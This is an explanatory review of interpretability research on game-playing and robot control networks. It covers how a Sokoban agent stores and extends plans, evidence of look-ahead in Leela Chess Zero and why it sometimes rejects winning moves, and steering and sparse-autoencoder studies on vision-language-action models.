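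Each probe read only the 32 activations that one layer holds for a given square, and it predicted both concepts far better than a probe that read the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helped the board probe considerably but hardly helped the others. The network therefore stores its prediction for a square at the matching position in its channels.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and longer routes replaced some blocked ones. Over five thinking steps, the predictions increasingly matched the agent's later moves. The pictures are selected examples, so they suggest that the network searches from both ends but don't show how consistently it does so.

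To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

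| Vectors added | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes a box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| From trained probes | 90.1–98.8% | 56.2–80.6% |
| Random, of similar size | 27.8–33.7% | 4.1–31.5% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. But the probes' vectors worked much more often in every layer, which is strong evidence that the stored predictions influence the agent's actions, at least on these simple levels.

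Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, on single moves in difficult levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They then changed the activations so that the probe predicted a different direction for the box, and the box moved in that direction in 49.3% of cases. The same test with a probe for the agent's own steps succeeded in only 7.1% of cases.

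Many of the failures with boxes involved pushes that would have trapped the box, so the researchers also calculated a best-case score, which counts a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box in an obvious way. On this measure, the box probe reached 82.5% and the agent probe 20.7%. After an intervention ended, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it instead.

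### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels. Most of the loops began within the first five steps. They suspected that the loops give the network time to finish its plan before it makes an irreversible push.

The probes support this. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, averaged 51.1% at the start of a loop, compared with 68.1% at similar times in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Interventions gave more direct evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with a pause of the same length, the agent then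 made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained versions of the network that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often standing still replaced walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Most loops therefore seem to be a way of waiting. It is still unknown what in the network starts a loop, and a probe for detecting whether the agent was in one did little better than always answering yes.

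### From probes to path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the network from the 2024 study and inspected all 96 of its channels by hand. They found that many of them can be read without a probe. A high value in a "box down" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box down from that square. (Some channels have their values shifted by a square or two, so the researchers had to line them up with the board first.)

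| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Future box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent movements in one direction | 10 |
| Movements in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three types, 59 channels in all, are the *path channels*. Some are short-term, covering roughly the next ten moves, and others are long-term, covering later moves. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the plan for the second push until the agent has made the first, and the plan then moves to a short-term channel.

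### The algorithm on a small board

Suppose that an open room contains a box at row 2, column 2, written (2, 2), and a target at (4, 4). The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Let D and R be the values of idealised "box down" and "box right" channels. Leaving out pushes to the left, the growth of a route can be written as

D(r, c) ← D(r, c) + a·D(r − 1, c) + a·D(r + 1, c) + b·R(r, c − 1) + b·R(r + 1, c).

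The first a term extends a route forwards. If the plan pushes the box down from the square above, the box will arrive at (r, c), and another push down would continue the route in a straight line. The second a term extends a route backwards, because a push down from (r, c) would move the box to a square from which the plan already continues. The two b terms do the same for routes that turn. The network's weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a is greater than b and routes tend to go straight. The formula is a simplification, because the network spreads the calculation over many channels and passes it through *gates*, which limit and multiply the sums.

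Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) describe a process that would run as follows on this board:

1. Kernels that read the image of the board start routes at both ends. They raise "down" and "right" at the box, and also "right" at (4, 3) and "down" at (3, 4), the squares from which a push would put the box on the target.
2. Other kernels, which the researchers call *plan-extension kernels*, lengthen the routes. "Down" at (2, 2) raises "down" at (3, 2), and "right" at (4, 3) raises "right" at (4, 2). The two segments now join, because a push down from (3, 2) takes the box to (4, 2). The other route grows in the same way through (2, 4).
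3. Negative signals from the image and from the channels that mark objects stop a route from running past the target or into a wall.
4. If (4, 2) were a wall, the values there would become negative. The plan-extension kernels would carry these negative values back to (3, 2) and then (2, 2), and so erase the lower route.
5. Without that wall, both routes reach the target, so "down" and "right" compete at (2, 2). Each direction lowers the other's value until only the stronger remains. The network's weights slightly favour "down", which breaks the tie.

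The network then converts the plan into a move. To push the box down, the agent must stand above it, so a kernel copies "box down" into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The next-action channels pick out the direction planned for the agent's current square and spread it across the whole board. The last layers turn that direction into the move. After the agent moves, the new image cancels the completed step.

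The plan-extension kernels therefore encode where each push moves a box, even though nobody gave the network the game's rules.

### Testing the account

The researchers first tested whether the path channels hold the plan. At every step, they set the stored values of certain channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. This erases information stored from earlier steps, except what the network can immediately recompute. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

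Next, they changed channel values to make the agent choose a different action. As with the best-case probe scores, they counted a success if this worked for any of the alternative actions.

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels (spread across the board) | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels (at the agent's square) | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1% |
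| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, from 2024 | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, because those channels carry a decision the network has already made. For box movements, the channels beat the probe by less than four points, which is within the margins of error, but their advantage is much clearer for the agent's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) think the probes had also put weight on channels that correlate with a movement without causing it. The agent channels still scored only 53.2%. The researchers attribute this to including moments when the agent is pushing a box, because these channels have no influence then.

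Other experiments tested single steps of the algorithm. On a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that connect "box down" and "box right" left both routes active, as the account of competition predicts. To test whether negative values erase blocked routes, the researchers made the negative values at certain walls positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated this on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned step had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The change prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

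The account also predicts that the agent usually takes the shortest route only because that route usually joins up first, not because the network compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. They tested only one level, but observations of ordinary play could rarely have distinguished this explanation from one based on comparing lengths.

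### Making the plans reach further

The account also suggested how to fix a failure on large boards. The network's last layers accept only one board size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next action from the channels. In the 2024 study, this probe agreed with the original layers on 77.9% of moves in medium levels. The network could then solve one winding level at 20 × 20 squares, but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40, because the values in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares.

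Stronger kernels should extend a plan further, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by a constant. The network then solved the 40 × 40 level. The constant is 1.4 in the paper's main text, but in the appendix the network succeeds with 1.2, and the plan in a run with 1.4 gets stuck in a loop. Multiplying by 1.2 also let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before.

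This is good evidence that fading caused the failure. It is weaker evidence for the specific role of the path channels, because multiplying only their kernels worked less well than multiplying all the memory kernels.

### Does the network search?

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by producing several plans, predicting their values and picking the best. The researchers found no sign that it held several plans at once or assigned a value to each. The number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

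The path channels change part of this picture, since they hold competing routes at the same time and the network selects one. The 2025 paper goes further, comparing the values in the path channels to a Q-function and presenting the network as an example of a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

The strength of a route's signal doesn't fall as the route gets longer, although each extra step lowers the return. The network can therefore prefer a 13-step route to a 7-step one if the longer route's signal is stronger. It generates and eliminates candidate plans, but signal strength is at best a rough substitute for predicted return. Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one defines the final choice of a plan.

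### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels and consider these channels "not very useful". The 10.5% drop doesn't establish this, because the 37 channels tested also included those for the next action and for objects. In addition, the test erased only the channels' memory. This had little effect on the next-action channels, which are essential for choosing a move, because the network can recompute them at every step. For the same reason, the unlabelled channels might be more important than the test suggests.

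In another check in the paper, the researchers tried to predict each channel's values from the board and the agent's future moves. For the unlabelled channels, the average correlation was about 0.16 when they used the board alone and 0.40 when they added the future moves. The figure for the path channels that combine several directions was only slightly higher, at 0.48. This is further evidence that some of the unlabelled channels may hold parts of the plan that the account leaves out.

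The labels came from visual inspection, and some of the published descriptions contain question marks or the word "unclear". The account also mostly leaves out the *cell state*, a second memory that each layer keeps alongside its channels. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step lowered the network's performance by 21.3%. Bush and colleagues had read and altered plans in the cell state of their own network.

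The kernels are also less tidy than the algorithm. The clear pattern of extending a route by one square appears when the researchers average many kernels. Most of the individual kernels they show for pushes down don't have this ideal pattern. According to the paper, most of the exceptions are shifted or include an extra square or two. But an average can look simple even if the individual kernels have different functions, so the formula above can't substitute for the network's actual weights.

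Some behaviour also remains unexplained. The agent sometimes saves walking by pushing one box part of the way, moving another, and then returning to the first, but the account doesn't cover how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle can also change which plan the network selects, with no apparent benefit.

### Other training runs and other networks

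A single network could have learned this algorithm by chance, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained the same way from different random initial weights. Instead of labelling channels by hand, they used an automatic rule that labels a channel if its values reliably separate the squares where a certain move will happen from the others. On the original network, the rule's labels for the box and agent channels matched the hand labels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

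By this rule, each of the four networks had 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels, including both short-term and long-term ones. The averaged plan-extension kernels looked similar in all four, and most also clearly showed the pattern of competing directions. This makes it unlikely that the main components are peculiar to one training run. But the check compared only channels and averaged kernels and didn't repeat the ablations and interventions, so the evidence that these components control the agent's moves remains strongest for the original network.

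All five networks also share a design that makes them unusually easy to interpret. Every channel is a map of the board, and kernels connect only neighbouring squares, much as a push moves a box by one square. In the 2024 study, a probe also found plans in a ResNet, which has no memory and recomputes everything at each move. The probe predicted future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3). The ResNet's plans formed from layer to layer within a single move and didn't improve over later steps. Similar plans can therefore come from a different process, and nobody has yet worked out the ResNet's algorithm in comparable detail.

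## Does a mechanism found inside the network decide its move?

Changing the Sokoban network's stored plans changed its moves, so the plans influence what it does. But other parts of a network also affect its output and can outweigh a plan. Researchers found thousands of positions in which one chess network shows signs of looking ahead and an earlier layer favours the winning move, yet the network plays a different one.

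The network comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with search. The main experiments use only the policy network, which outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs reach.

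Leela is a *transformer*, the same type of network as most language models. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, where a language model's are pieces of text. Each square has a list of 768 activations, and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, update these lists in turn. A layer first runs an *attention* step, which carries information between squares, and then a *feed-forward* step, which processes each square separately. The attention step has 24 *heads*. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table whose entries set how much information one square takes from another.

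### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

Leela scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the activations of the squares involved in future moves would also hold information about those moves. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move when each side's moves are counted separately. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

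They tested this with activation patching. First they altered the position slightly, such as by adding a pawn, so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move. They chose the alteration that least affected a much weaker chess network, because one that only the stronger network responds to is more likely to involve calculation than an obvious threat. They then patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the winning move's log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), fell.

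Patching the altered square had the largest effect in the early layers, and patching the square where the first move lands had the largest effect in the late layers. In the layers between, the square where the third move lands became important. At layer 10, patching it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching whichever of the remaining 61 squares mattered most lowered them by only 0.55, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

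Jenner and colleagues next looked for the route this information takes to the first move. When they patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention entries was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this entry, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though the drop was smaller in most. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

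Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves, so a "knight head" connects squares that are a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 such heads, for knights, bishops and rooks. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they then blocked information leaving the square where it lands. This information should include what the piece could do from its new square. Blocking it lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer winning lines.

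Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. The probe gives every square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t),

where h_y and h_t are the activations of y and of the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned matrices. (A learned constant is left out here.) The highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

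### Which positions the evidence covers

Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They discarded puzzles that the weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded any puzzle where Leela gave less than 50% probability to one of the player's moves in the winning line, so Leela's top choice was correct in every remaining puzzle. They reasoned that if Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect the network to represent the winning line.

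The filters also changed the mix of tactics. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the other puzzles, the effects were generally weaker, and zeroing the single entry in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that different heads matter in different types of position, so an account of L12H12 explains only part of Leela's look-ahead. L12H12 had its largest effect in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands elsewhere. It also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, mattered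 more in other lines.

Cruz also extended the experiments to longer lines. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move. Cruz concludes that Leela considers moves up to the seventh, but the evidence for the seventh is weak. Patching its landing square had a small effect, and a probe predicted that square only slightly better from Leela's activations than from those of a random network.

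A player who looks ahead also compares alternatives, but the 2024 study didn't test whether Leela does. Out of 4 million puzzles, Cruz found about 600 in which Leela's odds were split between two first moves and each led to a clear continuation. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the *other* line's first move, as expected if the two lines compete. But Cruz says these experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

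In one position that Cruz built by hand, the player has two ways to force checkmate on the second move. Leela played neither, but L12H12 attended mainly, though weakly, to the squares of those two lines. The signal for a winning line can therefore be present when Leela plays a different move.

### Reading a move from a middle layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) studied many such cases. This required knowing which move Leela would favour partway through its computation. For language models, researchers often use the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It skips the remaining layers by feeding a middle layer's activations straight into the part of the network that produces the output.

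In most modern transformers this is easy, because every step adds its result to a running total. Leela also normalises the total after each step. A layer computes

h′ = norm(αh + attention(h)), and then
h″ = norm(αh′ + feedforward(h′)),

where h stands for the activations entering the layer, α is a constant of about 2.34, and norm puts the activations on a standard scale and multiplies them by learned factors. Activations taken from layer 8 haven't yet passed through the later normalisations, so they may not be in the form that the output stage expects.

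Sandmann and colleagues solved this by running the remaining layers with their attention and feed-forward results set to zero, so that only the normalisations act. They also removed the constants that the later normalisations add, but keeping these changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Unlike some newer lenses, theirs has no extra parameters trained to match the final output. Such training would penalise disagreements with that output, which they wanted to study.

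The moves read in this way make sense as chess. In a tournament between the layers, playing the top move after layer 0 earned a rating of 609. The rating rose to 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. But the network doesn't settle gradually on one move. In a puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the top move is the sacrifice after layer 6, a losing queen check after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move after layer 12. The final output gives the sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

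### Puzzles with a forgotten solution

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required Leela to assign a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves of the winning line have been played.

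In one forgotten puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen with check and then checkmate with a rook. The queen move ranks first from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability is 57.0%. In the final output, its probability is 35.99%, just behind a losing pawn move at 36.12%.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. They counted look-ahead as present if patching this square had a bigger effect than 95% of the same patches on random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9% met this criterion. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles.

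Even so, the correct move might rank first in an earlier layer for some simpler reason. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13, the second-to-last. They then set certain attention entries to zero and checked whether the move still ranked first after that layer.

| Entries set to zero | Correct move no longer on top |
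|---|---|
| L12H12, from the third move's square to the first's | 29.9% |
| L12H12, all 4,095 other entries | 9.8% |
| The same third-to-first entry in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other entry in both heads | 7.5% |

Leela therefore needs information about the third move to find many of these solutions. But in more than half of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first with both entries cut. Sandmann and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. Simple rules of thumb may be enough to solve some of the remaining puzzles, so the results don't show that look-ahead found every forgotten solution.

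In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step. Only one feed-forward step remains before the output stage, so that step must displace the move. In the other 36.6%, the move no longer ranks first after the attention step.

### A preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and about three quarters of the correct moves that Leela rejects give check. In 68.3% of cases, Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither gives check nor captures. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play.

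They measured this with scores from Stockfish 8, the program that also supplied labels for the AlphaZero probes. For a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king, they calculated how much each legal move m would change Stockfish's score. They then averaged these changes using the move probabilities π(m) read from a layer:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)].

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers gave increasing weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and less weight to moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king.

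Sandmann and colleagues then used steering to counter this preference. They calculated which change to a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's Δc, and averaged the result over squares and ordinary game positions to get a vector of 768 numbers. Subtracting a multiple of this vector at every square reduces the concept's influence on Leela's policy.

The most effective version reduced the weight on opposing threats after layer 13, just before the last layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, half used to choose the strength and half to test it, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the strength that worked best on that set, the same vector recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside it. Random vectors helped far less.

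Leela's training does not seem to reward caution in these positions. Leela learns to match the results of its own search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Leela would therefore have been trained to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and caution that works well in ordinary games may have carried over to them.

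### Does Leela know that the rejected move wins?

Leela has a second output, the *value head*, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. The value head made these estimates from the positions after each move, whereas the policy has to choose from the position before it. The estimates therefore do not show that the network had already identified the correct move when it chose another.

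| Puzzles | Average chance of winning before the move | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

Before the move, the value head rates a loss in the forgotten puzzles as more likely than a win, at 36.3%. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, the estimated chance of winning rises from 8.3% to 99.3% after the queen move. The 97.0% therefore doesn't show that the network detects the win when it chooses its move, but it helps explain why the complete engine can recover from the mistake, because the engine's search tries moves and the value head then rates the resulting positions correctly.

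### What the steering result proves about the cause

Steering Leela away from caution is enough to bring back most of the forgotten solutions, but this doesn't show that caution removed them. On the general set, Leela solved 519 more puzzles with steering and failed 129 that it had solved without it. With steering, it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also 34.4% of the puzzles where no layer had found the solution. These figures imply that roughly 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore.

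Steering must therefore do more than undo an override. Bold play is correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so making Leela bolder in general should raise its puzzle score whatever caused the original mistakes. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles fits Sandmann and colleagues' explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the correct move usually ranks closer to the top in those puzzles and needs less steering to become Leela's choice.

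Sandmann and colleagues also raise the concern that a concept might merely mark certain types of move. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. A vector that made all such moves more likely, however risky, could recover many of the solutions even if it were unrelated to safety. The recovery rate therefore doesn't show whether the vector represents safety or just these types of move.

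A more direct test would be to find and remove only the part of the last feed-forward step that favours safe moves. If the correct moves then stayed on top, the case for caution as the cause would be much stronger. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements this preference. The shift towards safety in the late layers makes their explanation plausible, but the steering result alone doesn't prove it.

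### Whether the lens shows a decision

In normal operation, Leela's output stage receives only the activations from the last layer. The logit lens shows what a shortened network would play, but Leela never runs that network. The top move after layer 8 may therefore be a by-product of an unfinished calculation, not a decision that Leela later reverses, as the word "forgotten" suggests. Stopping early would make Leela much weaker, since the last layer raises its rating by about 600 points. Forgotten puzzles are the exceptions where the later layers make its play worse.

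A solution can also meet the definition by luck, because the correct move only has to rank first after one of many layers. Early layers tend to favour captures, and some middle layers favour checks. Among the forgotten solutions, 77.9% are captures and 76.9% are checks, so an early layer could rank the right move first without any calculation.

The late layers provide better evidence. The correct move ranks first after layer 13 in 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, about 44%, and the share rises to 63.4% after the last attention step. So in many puzzles the correct move ranks first just before the final feed-forward step, which then displaces it. Whether to call this a decision is still debatable. But the experiments that cut attention entries show that in many of these puzzles information about future moves supports the correct move, and the network still plays another.

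### Selected puzzles and predictions

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not have found a forgotten puzzle. They claimed only that Leela uses look-ahead in certain positions, and their evidence for that still stands. Their study does not show that Leela plays the winning move whenever look-ahead supports it, since no puzzle in their set could have contradicted this. They also assumed there was no reason to expect the winning line inside Leela when it fails to solve a puzzle, which turned out to be wrong for thousands of puzzles.

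The forgotten puzzles are also a selected group, because they include only failures and the requirement about later moves favours lines that Leela handles well once they have begun. The filtered sets contain more than one forgotten puzzle for every three solved ones. In the general set, the steering figures imply about 450 forgotten puzzles out of 10,000. Neither figure measures how often look-ahead determines Leela's move in ordinary games. To measure that, researchers would have to sample positions without regard to the move played, identify the move that look-ahead supports in each, and count how often Leela plays it. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal experiments on only one.

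In one forgotten puzzle where the player can force checkmate on the second move, Leela gives the correct move a final probability of 5.8%. Zeroing the single L12H12 entry lowers this to 1.0%. The mechanism makes the correct move almost six times as likely, but anyone who relied on it to predict Leela's move would be wrong. The ablation measures how much one part of the network adds to the correct move's chances, while predicting the move also requires knowing how strongly the rest of the network supports the alternatives.

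## Do the methods work on large robot models?

The largest control policies that researchers have tried to explain are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. A single robot action, such as shifting the gripper 2 millimetres to the left, means little until many more have followed, whereas Stockfish can judge a single chess move. Researchers therefore rely heavily on steering. For example, they push activations they have labelled "slow" and watch how the arm moves. Almost any strong push changes the arm's motion, so a change alone does not confirm the label. The evidence is stronger if the change matches the label, a random push of the same size doesn't produce it, and the robot can still do its task.

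### From images and an instruction to motor commands

π0.5, a model with about 3 billion weights from the company Physical Intelligence, works in two stages. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a list of tokens, one for each patch of the image. A vision-language model called PaliGemma processes these together with the tokens of the instruction. A smaller network, the *action expert*, reads PaliGemma's activations at each of its own 18 layers and produces the next 50 actions. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The expert produces them by *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and adjusts it over several steps until it forms a movement. The robot carries out the actions, the cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again.

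OpenVLA has 7 billion weights and no separate expert. It writes each action as seven tokens, much as a language model writes words, and each token selects one of 256 values. Both models learn by imitating demonstrations. Most of the studies below test them on LIBERO and report the share of attempts that succeed. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

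### Earlier work on small controllers

Steering began with much smaller networks. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) paired units with movements, such as turning, by matching how a unit's activation and a movement fluctuated over time. Activating a unit then triggered its movement, so a person could direct simulated cars and legged robots without retraining the networks. The labels were easy to check because they referred only to movements.

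*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses decision trees to describe when individual neurons respond, and measures how far each neuron specialises in one strategy. This measure doesn't show what happens when someone changes the neurons.

### Steering with words

A model that started out as a vision-language model has an output vocabulary of ordinary words, and Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used it to label parts of the network. The output of a feed-forward step is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

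FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ,

where the input x determines the weights fᵢ(x), but not the vectors wᵢ. Passing a vector through the model's output stage shows which words it makes more likely. For one vector in π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5 that outputs action tokens, these include "slow", "slowest" and "calm". To steer the robot, the researchers set the weights of a few such vectors to a fixed number.

They first steered OpenVLA in simulation, on ten long tasks with ten attempts per task in each setting. "Fast" vectors produced about 28% more movement on average than "slow" vectors. Since this compares two interventions with each other, it doesn't show whether "fast" vectors made the robot faster than it was without steering.

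Häon and colleagues then used π0-FAST on a physical UR5 arm. For one task, they trained it on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high level, with instructions that didn't mention the height. Over ten attempts per setting, raising six "low" vectors gave the lowest trajectories, while raising six randomly chosen vectors made little difference. This supports the label "low", although they tested only one random set. Raising the "high" vectors also had little effect. They suggest that the model's normal trajectory may already count as high, but the label "high" remains unconfirmed.

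The speed test is weaker because the arm carried out only the unsteered actions while the computer recorded what the steered model would have done. "Slow" vectors gave the smallest predicted movements, but this doesn't show that the robot can do the task slowly. Three of the six "slow" vectors also mainly promote forms of the word "safe", so the result can't be attributed to slowness alone. The study measures heights and speeds but doesn't report how often the steered robot completed its task.

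### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single unit or vector often mixes several concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large set. In the version that Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained on robot models, activations h become

z = TopK(W(h − b)), and the reconstruction is ĥ = Wᵀz + b.

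W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. With 1,024 activations and eight times as many features, each input is described by 64 of 8,192 features. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) ‖r − r̂‖².

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, r = h − ĥ is the part of h that the reconstruction missed, and r̂ is an estimate of r built from features that have stopped activating. This term brings those features back into use. Older versions keep all the features available and add a penalty λΣ|zᵢ| to limit how many are active.

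This loss does not take meaning or the robot's actions into account. People assign the labels afterwards, and even a nearly perfect reconstruction can lose something the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with a reconstruction that captured 99.9% of their variance, and the success rate fell from 68% to 0%. A small error can lead the policy to choose the wrong action token, and such errors add up over an episode. When they did the same with π0.5, whose actions are continuous, success stayed at 95% or more at every layer they tested.

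To avoid this damage, Jin and colleagues keep the original activations and add only the effect of an edit:

h′ = h + decode(z′) − decode(z),

where z′ is the edited list of features. If they change nothing, the policy runs exactly as before. But whatever the autoencoder fails to capture also remains active, without a label.

### Features linked to events

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026), Swann, McGranahan and colleagues labelled features by hand, comparing the features' activity with videos of the robot. According to Grant and colleagues, these features could steer which object π0.5 chose on a physical robot when the instruction was empty. This shows that a feature can influence the choice, but not that it can override a competing instruction.

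Jin and colleagues automated the search. They detected key moments in the gripper's path, such as a grasp or a release, grouped similar moments, and ranked features by whether their activity changed at those moments. They set the top features to zero, one at a time. The table shows the average success rates on LIBERO.

| Where the feature is | No edit | Top features by event timing | Top features by average activity | Random features |
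|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, PaliGemma, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the features ranked highest by event timing matter more than those ranked highest by average activity. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any feature near the top of either ranking stops the robot from working. Zeroing a strongly active feature also changes the activations more than zeroing a weak one, so part of the difference in effect between highly ranked and random features may come from the size of the change.

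Neither result confirms that a feature represents a particular event. When Jin and colleagues removed features chosen for one task, success on other tasks fell by nearly the same amount. A feature that is active during grasps but needed for every task may represent something much more general than grasping.

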